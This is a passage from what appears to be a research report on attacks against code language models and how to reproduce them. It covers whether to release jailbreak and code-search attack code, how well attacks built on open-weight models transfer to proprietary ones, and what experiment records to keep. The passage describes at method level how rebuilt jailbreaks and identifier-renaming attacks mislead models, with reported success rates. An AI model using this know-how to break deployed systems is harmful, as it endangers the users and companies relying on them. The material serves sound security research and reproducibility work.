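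Code that is easy to read also makes adaptive testing easier. Carlini and colleagues gave an AI agent 24 defences that Google had rewritten for a self-study course, as well as the 51 research implementations from the 46 papers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's success rate was 75% on the course versions and 13% on the research code. The two sets contain different defences, so readability may not explain the whole difference. Current models would probably do better on both.

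### When a rebuilt attack is weaker than the original

If the authors don't release their attack code, a second team has to write its own version from the paper. A small mistake in the wording of a prompt or the rule for retrying can make the attack fail more often. The team then reports a lower attack success rate (ASR), and the model looks safer.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this for jailbreaks of general chat models. It used AI agents to read each paper, write the attack and check their code against the paper's description. For five attacks, the agents worked once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the official code, which they could read but not run.

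| Version of the five attacks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the paper alone | 66.5% |
| Rebuilt with the official code | 86.3% |
| As first reported | 77.0% |

Using the official code raised the success rate by only about 5 points for the two simplest attacks, but by 48.6 points for GTA, the most elaborate one. GTA built with the code succeeded every time, so the version built from the paper alone presumably worked about half the time. A team that tested a new model with the weaker version might report that the model resisted half the attempts, although the official version could have broken it every time.

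The gap is probably larger for these five attacks than is usual, because Fang and colleagues chose some of them for how far the rebuilt versions had exceeded the published success rates. That selection also helps explain why the middle figure in the table is higher than the last.

Their full set of 30 attacks gives a less selective comparison. For 22 attacks the agents had official code, and the rebuilt versions came out an average of 2.0 points above the published rates. For the other eight, no usable code existed, and the rebuilt versions averaged

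(−0.7 + 1.1 − 11.8 − 6.0 − 7.5 − 8.5 + 2.0 − 4.2) / 8 ≈ −4.5 points.

The gap between the two groups is thus about 6 points instead of 20. The groups contain different attacks, so the code may not be the only reason for the gap. Both averages are also somewhat too favourable, because Fang and colleagues gave an attack an extra round of repairs only if its result was more than 10 points too low.

A team can check whether its rebuilt attack is too weak by first running it on the model from the original paper. If the published success rate was 90% and the team gets 60%, it knows its version is missing something. With an open-weight model, the team can still run this check years later.

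All 30 comparisons by Fang and colleagues used proprietary models. Ten used models that have since been retired, and the other 20 used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, which will be retired by mid-January 2027. After that, a team that rebuilds one of these attacks will have no easy way to tell whether its version is as strong as the original.

### Two papers that made different choices

Wang and colleagues decided not to publish the code for their attack on code search, "to mitigate the risk of potential misuse". They invite researchers who want to reproduce or extend the work to contact the first author.

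The paper gives the attack's formulas, the number of rounds, the value of the one adjustable weight and the rules for choosing valid names. An appendix covers cases in which a tokeniser joins a name to the punctuation beside it. Generating 10,000 attacked snippets with CodeT5+ took eight hours on one graphics card. A competent programmer could probably rebuild the attack in days, and an AI agent might need less time.

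Leaving the code unreleased therefore offers limited protection and makes the results harder to check. If a second team rebuilt the attack and found a smaller effect, it could not tell whether Wang and colleagues had made an error or its own version was weaker. It could at least calibrate its version on CodeT5+, whose weights are public.

Liu and colleagues, who tested robustness by changing descriptions, comments and code, published their replication package, including the datasets, on GitHub. They used only public models with fewer than 8 billion weights, partly so that others could repeat the work. The risk of misuse was low because most of their edits came from two public toolkits, ReCode and OpenAttack.

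Their results don't fully match ReCode's. In one test, a program translates the description of a task into another language and back, and the model then writes the code. For the open-weight model CodeGen-2B-mono, ReCode had reported a relative drop of 7.89%, while Liu and colleagues found no drop at all. On HumanEval's 164 problems, these figures correspond to:

| Study | Solved before the edit | Solved after |
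|---|---|---|
| ReCode | 38 | 35 |
| Liu and colleagues | 41 | 41 |

The 7.89% drop amounts to only three problems. The two studies' results also differed by three problems before any edits, so at least part of the disagreement comes from the basic set-up. Liu and colleagues suggest that the studies may have used different dataset versions, tokenisers or decoding methods, but didn't test these explanations. Both studies published their code and used a model anyone can download, so a third team could find the cause by swapping one component at a time.

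### The case for withholding

The main argument for withholding attack code is that criminals could use it. Most people who would like to misuse a model can't turn a research paper into a working program, and ready-made code removes that obstacle. Fang and colleagues published their own system, and they acknowledge that it carries this risk because it makes known jailbreaks easier to run on a large scale.

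Published attacks can also work on models released later. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The average success rate was 29.5%, and six attacks never worked. But one attack, from an October 2025 paper, succeeded 94% of the time, so anyone with working code for it could usually get past the new model's refusals.

No study seems to have measured how often attackers use researchers' code in the case of code models. In ordinary software security, specialists treat public exploit code as a sign that attacks on a flaw are more likely. But this doesn't prove that the code causes the attacks, because the flaws that most interest researchers often interest criminals too.

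The harm also depends on how realistic the experiment was. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, each query had its own pool of candidates, and the attack targeted a tenth of the irrelevant ones. The mean reciprocal rank of the proprietary search model Voyage-code-3 fell from 87.06 to 9.52. This score is the average of one divided by the position of the right answer, scaled so that 100 means the right answer always came first.

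In a more realistic test, 20 queries searched one shared collection of 500 snippets, and the researchers added one attacked snippet per query. The score of OASIS, an open-weight search model, fell from 78.9 to 67.0, but the right answer stayed among the first five results as often as before. The attack could still cause serious harm if a programmer copied malicious code from the top of the list, but it would not make code search useless.

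Another argument for withholding is that nobody can repair an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If OpenAI learns of a new jailbreak, it can add a filter to its own service. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish new weights and hope that people switch, while the old copies remain in use.

How much releasing attack code matters depends on who runs the model and who gets hurt. If a criminal runs an open-weight model, a published jailbreak adds little, because the criminal can already retrain it to stop refusing or download a copy someone else has altered.

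The argument is stronger when a company uses an open-weight model to search code or detect vulnerabilities, and an outsider supplies the inputs. The company may not know that an attack exists, and its model won't change until someone replaces it. There may also be no good replacement. Wang and colleagues tried two retrained models, but one remained vulnerable to a new attack and the other was poor at search.

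### The case for release

The strongest argument for releasing the code is that readers can't check an attack paper without it. The reported success rate may depend on a lenient judge, a favourable setting or a mistake in the script, and the paper's text rarely reveals which. Releasing the code also exposes mistakes that make an attack look weaker than it is, which are more dangerous because they give false reassurance.

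Releasing the code also helps defenders. A company that wants to know whether its code-search tool is vulnerable has to run the attack on its own model, because testing with old attack snippets is not enough. AutoAttack shows how useful a shared tool can be, since it quickly exposes defences that do well only against weak attacks. Attackers can use the same tool, but they need it less because they only have to find one method that works, while defenders have to check many.

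Advocates of release also argue that withholding code achieves little because attacks are easy to rebuild. GPT-2 is a much larger example. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of this language model because of possible misuse. According to Yang and colleagues' survey of attacks on code models, others replicated it for about $50,000 before the full release.

AI agents have greatly reduced the time and labour needed to rebuild attacks. Fang and colleagues' agents took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack with no human help, and 82% of runs finished within an hour. They relied mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, which newer models have since overtaken. Even without official code, the agents got within 12 points of the published success rate for all eight attacks, and within 5 points for four of them.

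Fang and colleagues did not try attacks that need a model's gradients, such as the one on code search. Their system would need new components to run such attacks.

Withholding attack code probably hinders verification more than misuse, at least when the paper describes the attack in full. If agents can rebuild attacks so easily, researchers also have less need for the official code, but a weak copy harms them more than it harms criminals. A criminal can see whether the attack has worked and keep adjusting it until it does. A researcher testing a new model doesn't know what success rate to expect, and may stop at 50% without realising that the original attack would have reached 100%.

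This argument is weaker if the authors withhold both the code and details an attacker would need, such as a prompt or a key step. That gives more protection, but readers then have even less reason to believe the result.

### Between full release and none

Authors can also delay releasing the code until a developer has had time to respond. This works best for hosted models. Researchers told OpenAI and Google that token probabilities could reveal part of a model, and published their paper after both companies had changed their APIs. Security researchers often give software companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

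The developer of an open-weight model can use a delay in the code's release to improve the next version and to warn companies that host the current one. Neither step protects people who already have the old weights and miss the warning. A delay also helps little if nobody knows how to fix the problem, as seems to be the case for the attack on code search. In that case, the authors should set a fixed release date so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

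A third possibility is to give the code only to people whom the authors or an institution have checked. Wang and colleagues chose the simplest form, an email to the first author. It is free, but it depends on one person, who may change jobs, lose interest or prefer not to help a critic. In a 2022 biomedical study, Gabelica and colleagues requested data for 1,792 papers that listed their data as available on request, and received it for only 6.8% of them.

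A gated repository on the Hub would be more reliable, because it keeps the files in one place and lets several people share the work of approving requests. A university or conference could also hold the code and publish rules about who qualifies for access. It could then give access to a team that wanted to check the result, even if the authors objected. Nobody can stop an approved user from passing on a copy, so vetting is more useful for limiting casual misuse than for keeping the code secret.

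Authors who don't want to release the attack can still release their scoring code and the model's replies, which lets readers check the arithmetic, the judge and many of the paper's claims. For jailbreaks, the replies may contain harmful instructions. Authors can remove the dangerous passages and publish the judge's decisions, but readers then can't check the decisions that matter most.

Wang and colleagues could also have published their altered snippets, which are harmless pieces of code with misleading names, matched to queries from public benchmarks. The snippets affected other models too, so anyone could have used them to test a new code-search model under the same conditions. But they would have been a misleading test of any defence trained against them, as the old snippets were for the researchers' own retrained model, which reduced their effect by 90%.

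For most robustness studies of code models, full release seems the better choice. Renaming variables or rewording a comment gives an attacker few new abilities, and a second team needs the exact edits to reproduce the results. Withholding code is easier to justify when an attack could hurt people who run an unpatched model, particularly if the paper doesn't already explain how to rebuild the attack. The authors can then publish the altered inputs, the scoring code and any defence, and leave the code that searches for those inputs with an institution where other researchers can apply for access.

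### What conferences require

Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has expected authors to share their artefacts by default. Each submission must discuss its ethical risks and explain how it meets the open-science policy, and authors who withhold anything must say why. The conference checks that the artefacts of accepted papers are available. Authors can also ask reviewers to test whether the code works and reproduces the results.

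This policy still lets authors withhold a dangerous attack, but they have to justify the decision to reviewers before publication. Reviewers can then ask whether a partial release would be enough. An availability check also catches dead links and empty repositories, though it can't show that the code will still run two years later.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gives authors more discretion. Every submission must include a checklist on which authors state whether the paper provides open access to its data and code. They may answer no if they give a reason. Reviewers should not reject a paper merely because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark. The paper must still offer some reasonable way to reproduce its results, such as a full description of the method.

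The NeurIPS checklist also includes questions about possible harm and about safeguards for releasing data or models that people could easily misuse. It lists "providing defenses in addition to attacks" as one way to reduce harm. A paper like *Vulnerable Code Search* could probably meet these rules with its detailed description and a sentence about misuse. At USENIX Security, its authors would have to release the altered snippets or persuade reviewers that even those were too risky to publish.

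## Do findings on open-weight code models hold for proprietary ones?

Researchers often test an open-weight model and draw conclusions about proprietary ones. Evertz and colleagues call doing this without enough testing the "surrogate fallacy", and found it in 47.2% of the papers in their sample.

An open-weight model is a practical stand-in for a proprietary one because it costs little, its weights don't change, and researchers can look inside it. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) trained seven open-weight models to identify which programmer wrote a piece of code, then measured which parts of the code each model relied on. They left out GPT-4 and similar models because they could neither retrain them for the task nor see their internal representations.

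Papers that generalise from an open-weight model to a proprietary one often conflate the claim that an attack built on the first also works on the second with the claim that the two are equally robust. Suppose an attack breaks 20 of 100 answers from the open-weight model, and the same altered programs break 5 of 100 from the proprietary one. The attack has transferred, but the 20% failure rate doesn't apply to the proprietary model. Conversely, two models might each have 20 of 100 answers broken when attacked separately, even though the edits that work on one don't work on the other.

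### Attacks on code search

Wang and colleagues developed a renaming attack that makes irrelevant code rank highly in code search. They chose the new names using CodeT5+, which has only 110 million parameters, then tested the same altered snippets on other models, including the open-weight OASIS and Nomic-embed-code and the proprietary Voyage-code-3. The test used 10,000 query-snippet pairs in Python and another 10,000 in C++.

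Each model has its own similarity scale, so the table also gives the average rise as a percentage of the gap between the model's average scores for right answers and for irrelevant code. At 100%, the attack would raise a typical irrelevant snippet's score to that of a typical right answer.

| Model tested | Python snippets that scored higher | Rise as a share of the gap | C++ snippets that scored higher | Rise as a share of the gap |
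|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (attacked directly) | 99.0% | 116% | 98.7% | 98% |
| OASIS | 99.0% | 85% | 98.3% | 42% |
| Nomic-embed-code | 99.0% | 99% | 98.0% | 51% |
| Voyage-code-3 | 99.0% | 81% | 98.5% | 41% |

The attack transferred almost every time, but its strength varied. A team that tested only CodeT5+ on C++ would have correctly suspected that Voyage-code-3 was vulnerable, but overestimated the effect by a factor of more than two.

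Building the attack on a stand-in model also took far fewer queries. Wang and colleagues adapted an older attack that searches by querying the target model's API. For 1,000 pairs, it used about 10.8 million calls to Voyage-code-3 and raised the similarity score by 5 points, while the transferred attack used 1,000 calls and raised the score by 28 points.

The altered snippets also misled two proprietary chat models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had to pick the function that matched a description. With two altered snippets among the candidates, accuracy fell by an average of 17.6 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 17.0 for Gemini-3.1-Pro across five programming languages.

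The attack normally keeps the style of each name, so a camelCase name gets a camelCase replacement. Without this rule, the attack was slightly stronger on CodeT5+ and Nomic-embed-code, but the two chat models lost only about 4 points. Wang and colleagues think the chat models were less affected because the incoherent names were less convincing. A team that tuned the attack on CodeT5+ alone would probably have dropped the rule and reported that the attack hardly transfers to chat models.

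A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a proprietary model is safe, because a different version of the attack might work. Even an attack built directly on the target model can miss the worst case. On Python, snippets built on OASIS raised its scores by 13.7 points, but snippets built on CodeT5+ raised them by 18.2.

The figures above for Voyage-code-3 are similarity scores for single query-snippet pairs. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the attack harmed its search results, but only in the test that gave each query its own pool of candidates. They ran the more realistic test, which used one shared collection, only on open-weight models, so nobody yet knows how much the attack would harm Voyage-code-3 in that test.

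### Why did the attack transfer?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from overlapping data, but they couldn't check because few of the models have public training details. Open weights don't solve this problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

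Another possible cause is that the models all rely heavily on identifier names. If so, an attack on names should work on all of them, even if they learned from different code. *CLARC* (2026), a code-search benchmark by three of the same researchers and a colleague, replaced identifiers with neutral or random names, and every model did much worse, including Voyage-code-3.

Voyage-code-3 may be derived from a Qwen model, since it and OASIS use the same tokeniser, a modified version of the one in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2. That would make Voyage-code-3 a less independent check than it seems. A shared origin probably doesn't explain the results for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which come from other developers.

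To separate these causes, researchers could train two models of the same design on code that doesn't overlap and see whether the attack still transfers. If shared data is the cause, the attack might fail on a model trained mostly on a company's private code.

### Twelve models from 2023 and 2024

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (Hossen and Hei, 2025) directly compares the robustness of open-weight and proprietary models. The study was first posted in November 2024, and the models it tested are now several generations old. GPT-4 Turbo added up to three misleading lines to each programming problem, such as an unused variable or a comment suggesting a wrong method. It did this without access to the tested models' answers, so the attack wasn't tailored to any of them.

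The problems came from HumanEval and from MBPP, a set of 427 short Python exercises. Each model generated ten answers per problem at a temperature of 0.4. The table gives pass@1 before and after the attack, with the relative drop.

| Model | HumanEval | Drop | MBPP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Instruct 7B | 40.1 → 29.9 | 25% | 51.1 → 38.2 | 25% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct 13B | 45.2 → 36.9 | 18% | 61.5 → 45.9 | 25% |
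| CodeLlama-Instruct 34B | 49.1 → 42.7 | 13% | 62.4 → 46.6 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 6.7B | 72.6 → 61.2 | 16% | 73.6 → 63.2 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 33B | 75.7 → 66.1 | 13% | 78.3 → 67.8 | 13% |
| OctoCoder 15B | 38.0 → 25.8 | 32% | 54.8 → 42.5 | 22% |
| Phind 34B | 73.4 → 60.7 | 17% | 74.1 → 60.8 | 18% |
| WizardCoder 15B | 55.3 → 36.3 | 34% | 61.6 → 46.4 | 25% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 76.6 → 63.2 | 17% | 78.0 → 67.4 | 14% |
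| Claude 3 Sonnet (proprietary) | 82.3 → 62.6 | 24% | 78.7 → 61.7 | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (proprietary) | 74.8 → 56.2 | 25% | 79.2 → 64.7 | 18% |
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 92.7 → 90.2 | 3% | 87.0 → 74.9 | 14% |

Hossen and Hei conclude that the proprietary models were more resilient, but on average these lost only slightly less than the open-weight models, 17% against 21% on HumanEval and 18% against 20% on MBPP. The HumanEval difference is due entirely to GPT-4o, since the other two proprietary models lost more than the average open-weight model. On MBPP, the larger DeepSeek-Coder lost slightly less than GPT-4o.

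Robustness differed more between model families than between open and proprietary models. Larger models were more robust only in some cases. CodeLlama's drop on HumanEval was half as large with 34 billion parameters as with 7 billion, but its drop on MBPP stayed at 25%. The larger WizardCoder was much more robust than the smaller one, perhaps because it is based on a DeepSeek-Coder model.

The study also tested a simple defence, warning the models in the prompt that the problem might contain misleading code. On MBPP, the warning recovered between 54% and 77% of the lost performance for the three proprietary models, but made two of the three CodeLlama models slightly worse. Researchers who used CodeLlama as a stand-in for the proprietary models might have rejected the defence, even though it worked quite well on the proprietary ones.

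### Newer comparisons

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, gave 16 newer models the same altered programs and asked what each program would return. One kind of edit combined renamed identifiers, rewritten conditions and junk code. The other three added misleading comments, misleading print statements or a plausible but wrong hint. Averaged over the four kinds, the relative drops were:

| | Proprietary | Open-weight |
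|---|---|---|
| Models that reason before answering | 3.3% (4 models) | 6.4% (3 models) |
| Models that answer directly | 15.7% (4 models) | 26.1% (5 models) |

The proprietary models did better in both groups, but reasoning mattered more than whether the weights were open. DeepSeek-V3 lost 28.3%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, lost 2.8%, less than the proprietary Claude Sonnet 4 (6.5%). The best stand-in for a proprietary reasoning model is therefore probably an open-weight model that also reasons.

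The type of edit matters too. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight reasoning model, lost only 2.5% to the structural edits but 27.6% to misleading comments. OpenAI's o4-mini had a similar weakness, losing 0.5% to the structural edits and 13.6% to misleading comments.

Spiess and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave each of 684 Python functions ten new inputs and left the code unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy at predicting outputs fell from 99.1% to 79.6%, while the 11 open-weight models lost 1.1 points on average. The open-weight models were more robust by this measure, but GPT-5.2 predicted all ten outputs correctly for 56% of the functions, compared with 33% for the best open-weight model.

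The much smaller GPT-5 Nano barely lost accuracy and got all ten right in 83% of cases. Spiess and colleagues guess that OpenAI quantised it, which might have made it more robust. The difference could also come from how much each model reasoned, because the study left each API at its default settings. Either way, testing only one of these OpenAI models would have given the wrong impression of the other.

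Even the same model's results can differ between tests. In *TREAT*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the least performance of the nine models that answered directly. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025), which reworded programming tasks, it lost up to 68% on medium-difficulty tasks with distracting constraints, while the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, changed by less than 5%.

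The direction of an effect seems to carry over to proprietary models better than its size does. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) altered coding prompts at the character, word or paragraph level. All six open-weight models did worse at all three levels, and four proprietary ones, including GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, did worse under most types of noise.

### How far behind are the stand-ins?

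The best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, 368. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the proprietary labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

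Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open models have lagged proprietary ones by an average of four months since January 2026, based on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. If that pattern still holds, public benchmarks such as HumanEval make open stand-ins look closer to proprietary models than they are.

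However, researchers rarely use the best open-weight models as stand-ins for proprietary ones, so the gap in many robustness studies is years rather than months. CodeT5+, for example, dates from 2023. The open-weight models that Spiess and colleagues tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and the best of them predicted 67% of the original outputs correctly, compared with 99% for GPT-5.2.

A large gap in ability between the open-weight and proprietary models distorts the comparison, because a weak model gets few answers right to begin with and its score has little room to fall. A stronger model may also be better at detecting comments that contradict the code. Very large open-weight models are closer in ability to proprietary ones, but they need many GPUs, which removes some of their cost advantage.

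### Differences in training and service

An open-weight model may have different weaknesses from the proprietary model it stands in for, even if the two are equally capable. In the experiments by Dipongkor and colleagues, robustness depended on which features a model used, not simply on its size. Four small models relied on many kinds of token, so when an edit changed one kind, they could still use the others. Larger models relied on fewer kinds. Two of the small models were trained to treat renamed or reordered versions of a program as equivalent, and they were more robust to those edits than the models they were based on. A proprietary developer may have trained its model in a similar way without disclosing it.

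Hosted models can also have filters and fallbacks that a downloaded model lacks. Mozilla's report notes that its scores for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol are for deployed systems with fallbacks. These safeguards matter little when a robustness test only renames variables, but they may stop a jailbreak that works on an open-weight stand-in. The stand-in can still show how the jailbreak affects a model without safeguards, which is useful if the hosted model's filter later fails.

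### When the open-weight model is the subject

A finding about an open-weight model can matter even if it doesn't hold for proprietary models, because many people use open-weight models. Many companies host them for customers, and Hugging Face used one to investigate the July intrusion. People choose them partly for their price. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 was three index points behind the leading proprietary model and cost 60% as much.

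A company that runs Nomic-embed-code for its own code search has reason to worry about the attack by Wang and colleagues, whether or not it works on Voyage-code-3. An experiment on the open weights tests the model the company uses, although a quantised copy or a different prompt template could change the result.

Coding agents are a harder case. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that most entries on the leaderboards of SWE-bench, which tests whether systems can fix real bugs, relied on proprietary models. Entries that used only open models generally scored lower but were easier to reproduce and adapt. A robustness study limited to open models would miss most of the systems on those leaderboards.

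### What would justify a general claim?

A study that generalises about code models should test several model families, because one family can be unusually robust or fragile. Three sizes of CodeLlama count as one family for this purpose. The study should also estimate how far its prediction might be off for a model it hasn't tested. If k models have an average drop m and the standard deviation of their drops is s, an approximate 95% range for another model is

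m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where t comes from a standard statistical table and grows as k shrinks. The five open-weight models in *TREAT* that answered directly lost 22.1%, 22.9%, 26.4%, 28.3% and 30.9%. For five models t is 2.78, so the range is

26.1 ± 2.78 × 3.68 × √1.2 = 26.1 ± 11.2,

or about 15% to 37%. The drops for GPT-4o (20.7%) and GPT-4.1 (22.9%) are inside it. Those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (12.5%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (6.7%) are not. The formula assumes that the new model resembles the tested ones, which proprietary models may not. It also treats the five as independent, although two are Llama models and two are Qwen models. For the three open-weight reasoning models, the same calculation gives 6.4 ± 25.7, which is too wide to be useful.

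The study therefore also needs a direct check on proprietary models. This can be cheap if the researchers have already done the search on a stand-in. Sending 164 original and 164 altered problems to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $21 at the prices and answer lengths in the earlier cost example, and five repetitions would cost about $105. If the attack works, the researchers have shown that this model is vulnerable, and they can report the size of the effect with its own margin of error. To say anything about proprietary models in general, they would need to repeat the check on models from several developers.

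## What should a study record so that others can repeat it?

While an experiment is running, researchers can record most of what a second team would need to repeat it, but they often can't recover that information afterwards. A script may delete a model's replies after scoring them, and the provider may have retired the snapshot that produced them by the time a reviewer asks which one it was.

### Three sets of advice

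Baltes and 21 colleagues wrote eight guidelines for software engineering studies that use language models, and last revised them in June 2026. They distinguish requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). Evertz and colleagues give a shorter, unranked list for security research. Siddiq and colleagues give advice for each kind of fault they found, and want conferences to enforce some of it. The table compares their main recommendations.

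| Item | Baltes and colleagues | Evertz and colleagues | Siddiq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Required | Yes | Yes |
| Date of access | Required | Yes | For proprietary models |
| Commit hash or checksum | Recommended | For open models | Commit hash or release tag |
| Quantisation | Recommended | Yes | Not listed |
| Hardware | Required if the study measures speed | Not listed | Yes |
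| Prompts | All, required | Prompt format | All templates |
| Model's replies | All, recommended | Not listed | Samples |
| Repeated runs | Recommended | Not listed | Not listed |
| Open model as a baseline | Recommended | Not listed | For studies of proprietary models |

The items that Baltes and colleagues require are not enough for a robustness study. A paper could report all of them without giving the quantisation level, even though heavy quantisation made Ollama's CodeLlama much easier to attack.

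Baltes and colleagues tell reviewers to treat missing version details as a minor revision in most cases. That is reasonable if a study's authors kept their logs, but without logs they can't supply the details once the model has been retired.

### The Reproducibility Maturity Model

Siddiq and colleagues also propose the Reproducibility Maturity Model (RMM), a scale for grading artefacts. The grade depends on whether the files are accessible, whether the authors describe the software and hardware and fix exact versions, whether the code runs from start to finish, and whether the licences allow reuse.

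| Level | State of the artefact |
|---|---|
| RMM-0 | Files are missing or inaccessible, or versions are unspecified |
| RMM-1 | The code works at publication, but needs manual steps and may break when other software changes |
| RMM-2 | Everything runs automatically, with exact versions, permanent hosting and clear licences |
| RMM-3 | The artefact meets RMM-2, and an outside team has reproduced the results with it unmodified |

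The scale improves on a badge because it separates code that runs today from code that should still run in five years. But Siddiq and colleagues probably overestimate how many papers reach RMM-2. They put it at 85 of their 640 papers, or 13.3%, the same share in which they found no faults. RMM-2 requires a description of the hardware, and they counted 572 papers without one, so at most 68 can qualify. Their description of RMM-2 also calls for containers, and only 33 papers supported Docker, the best-known container software.

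A study of a proprietary model can't reach RMM-2 because nobody outside the company can host the model permanently or license it for reuse. Siddiq and colleagues suggest judging studies of proprietary and open models separately. Studies of proprietary models would have to include an open baseline, and studies of open models would have to pin their whole software environment.

### A record for an open-weight model

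Suppose a team repeats the renaming experiment on HumanEval, this time with random sampling. It runs the 164 original and 164 renamed problems ten times each, which gives 3,280 answers. The record below shows what the team should write down about the model. The settings and hashes are invented, and a real record would give each hash in full.

| Item | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
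| Repository | `Qwen/Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct` | The second team tests the base model or another size |
| Commit hash | `4c1e…09bd` | The script downloads newer files under the same name |
| SHA-256 of each weight file | `a90f…77c2` and others | If the repository disappears, nobody can verify a stranger's copy |
| Quantisation and number format | None, BF16 | The second team runs a smaller copy with different weaknesses |
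| Chat template and system prompt | Template from the same commit, plus one complete prompt as the model received it | The engine adds the wrong markers or a default system prompt |
| Engine | SGLang 0.5.3, deterministic mode, container hash `e7b2…51f0` | Other kernels or defaults change some answers |
| Hardware and batch size | One Nvidia H100, 16 requests at a time | Rounding differences change near-tied tokens |
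| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, top-p 0.95, at most 1,024 tokens | The engine uses its own defaults or cuts answers short |
| Generation seeds | 0 to 9, one per run | The second team gets different random draws and can't check individual answers |

If the team uses a quantised copy, it should also record the quantisation method, the number of bits, any importance matrix and the file's hash.

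Baltes and colleagues give a much shorter example for Ollama, consisting of a model name, a tag and a checksum, and show that one command runs the model. The command contains only the name and tag, so if someone has since attached the tag to another file, the command will run that file. The second team therefore still needs to compare the file's checksum with the recorded one.

Whatever the model, the team should publish the renaming script with its seed, all 328 prompts, and the scoring code with its time limits. Without the renamed prompts, a second team might draw different variable names, and without the scoring code it might reject answers the first team accepted. A jailbreaking study should also identify its judge as precisely as it identifies the model under test. Evertz and colleagues recommend checking a meaningful sample of the judge's decisions by hand if the judge is a language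 model.

### A record for a proprietary model

For the same experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic will retire on 22 January 2027, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` | The second team tests a different version |
| Dates of access | 1 to 3 December 2026, with a time for each request | Nobody can check whether a server fault affected the results |
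| Endpoint | Anthropic's own API, version 2023-06-01 | A newer API version rejects the temperature setting, or a cloud partner serves the model differently |
| Settings, including defaults | Temperature 0.2, top-p unset, reasoning off, at most 1,024 tokens | Defaults change, or hidden reasoning uses up the token limit |
| Seeds | None, because the API ignores them | Readers expect exact repeats |
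| Full prompts | All 328, with system prompt and formatting | Small differences in wording change the answers |
| Raw replies | All 3,280, with the model name and reason for stopping that the API returned | Nobody can check the score after the model's retirement |
| Refusals and fallbacks | None | Blocked requests count as wrong answers, or another model's replies count as Claude's |
| Unknown | Number format, engine, hardware, batch size, exact chat template | Readers can't tell an oversight from something the provider keeps secret |

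The last row follows the advice of Baltes and colleagues to report everything a commercial service discloses and to acknowledge whatever it does not disclose as a limitation. For some models, OpenAI has returned a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced an answer. If the fingerprint changes during an experiment, the team knows that something on the server has changed. But researchers cannot ask OpenAI to run an old configuration again.

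### What saved replies are good for

At 500 tokens each, the 3,280 replies would take up about 7 megabytes, so there is little reason to publish only a sample. After the model has gone, other researchers can still use them to:

- **Correct the scoring.** HumanEval's original release contained faulty tests, and anyone can run saved programs against corrected ones. They could also remove formatting marks like those that made many of GPT-4's programs fail in 2023.
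- **Find the cause of a failed reproduction.** If the saved programs get their old scores in the new test environment, the environment isn't to blame.
- **Apply a new measure.** A team interested in security could scan the same programs for SQL injection.

A second team that has only the saved replies can't tell how the model would have answered a different prompt, so it can't try new variable names, run ALERT's search or add a warning to the system prompt. It could use the replies to test a filter that inspects finished programs, but not to test an adaptive attack against that filter.

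For agents, Baltes and colleagues recommend saving each tool call with its arguments, its result and its place in the sequence. They also recommend publishing the tool descriptions, because their wording and even their order can affect which tool a model picks. They cite Bouzenia and Pradel's public dataset of 120 runs by three software engineering agents. Researchers can use such logs to see where a run went wrong, but not to continue it with a retired model.

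Baltes and colleagues recommend saving replies in benchmark studies but do not require it, and for agents they accept logs of representative runs. For a proprietary model, publishing all replies should be required unless they contain private or dangerous material. The replies are the only part of the model's behaviour that researchers can preserve.

### How many runs are enough?

Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks, 64% of which reported a single run without controlling for randomness. They recommend repeating experiments and justifying the number of runs, but don't specify a number because how many are needed depends on how much the results vary.

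A short pilot can measure that variation. If the result has a standard deviation of s between runs, and the team wants a margin of error of m, it needs about

R = (1.96 × s / m)²

runs. Suppose five pilot runs of the renaming experiment give drops in pass@1 with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the team wants a margin of 1.5 points. The formula gives 6.8, which rounds up to 7. It is slightly too optimistic for small numbers, and with the appropriate value from a t table the answer is 10. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many runs.

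Suppose the ten runs then give an average drop of 12.2 points with a standard deviation of 1.9. The 95% interval for the average is

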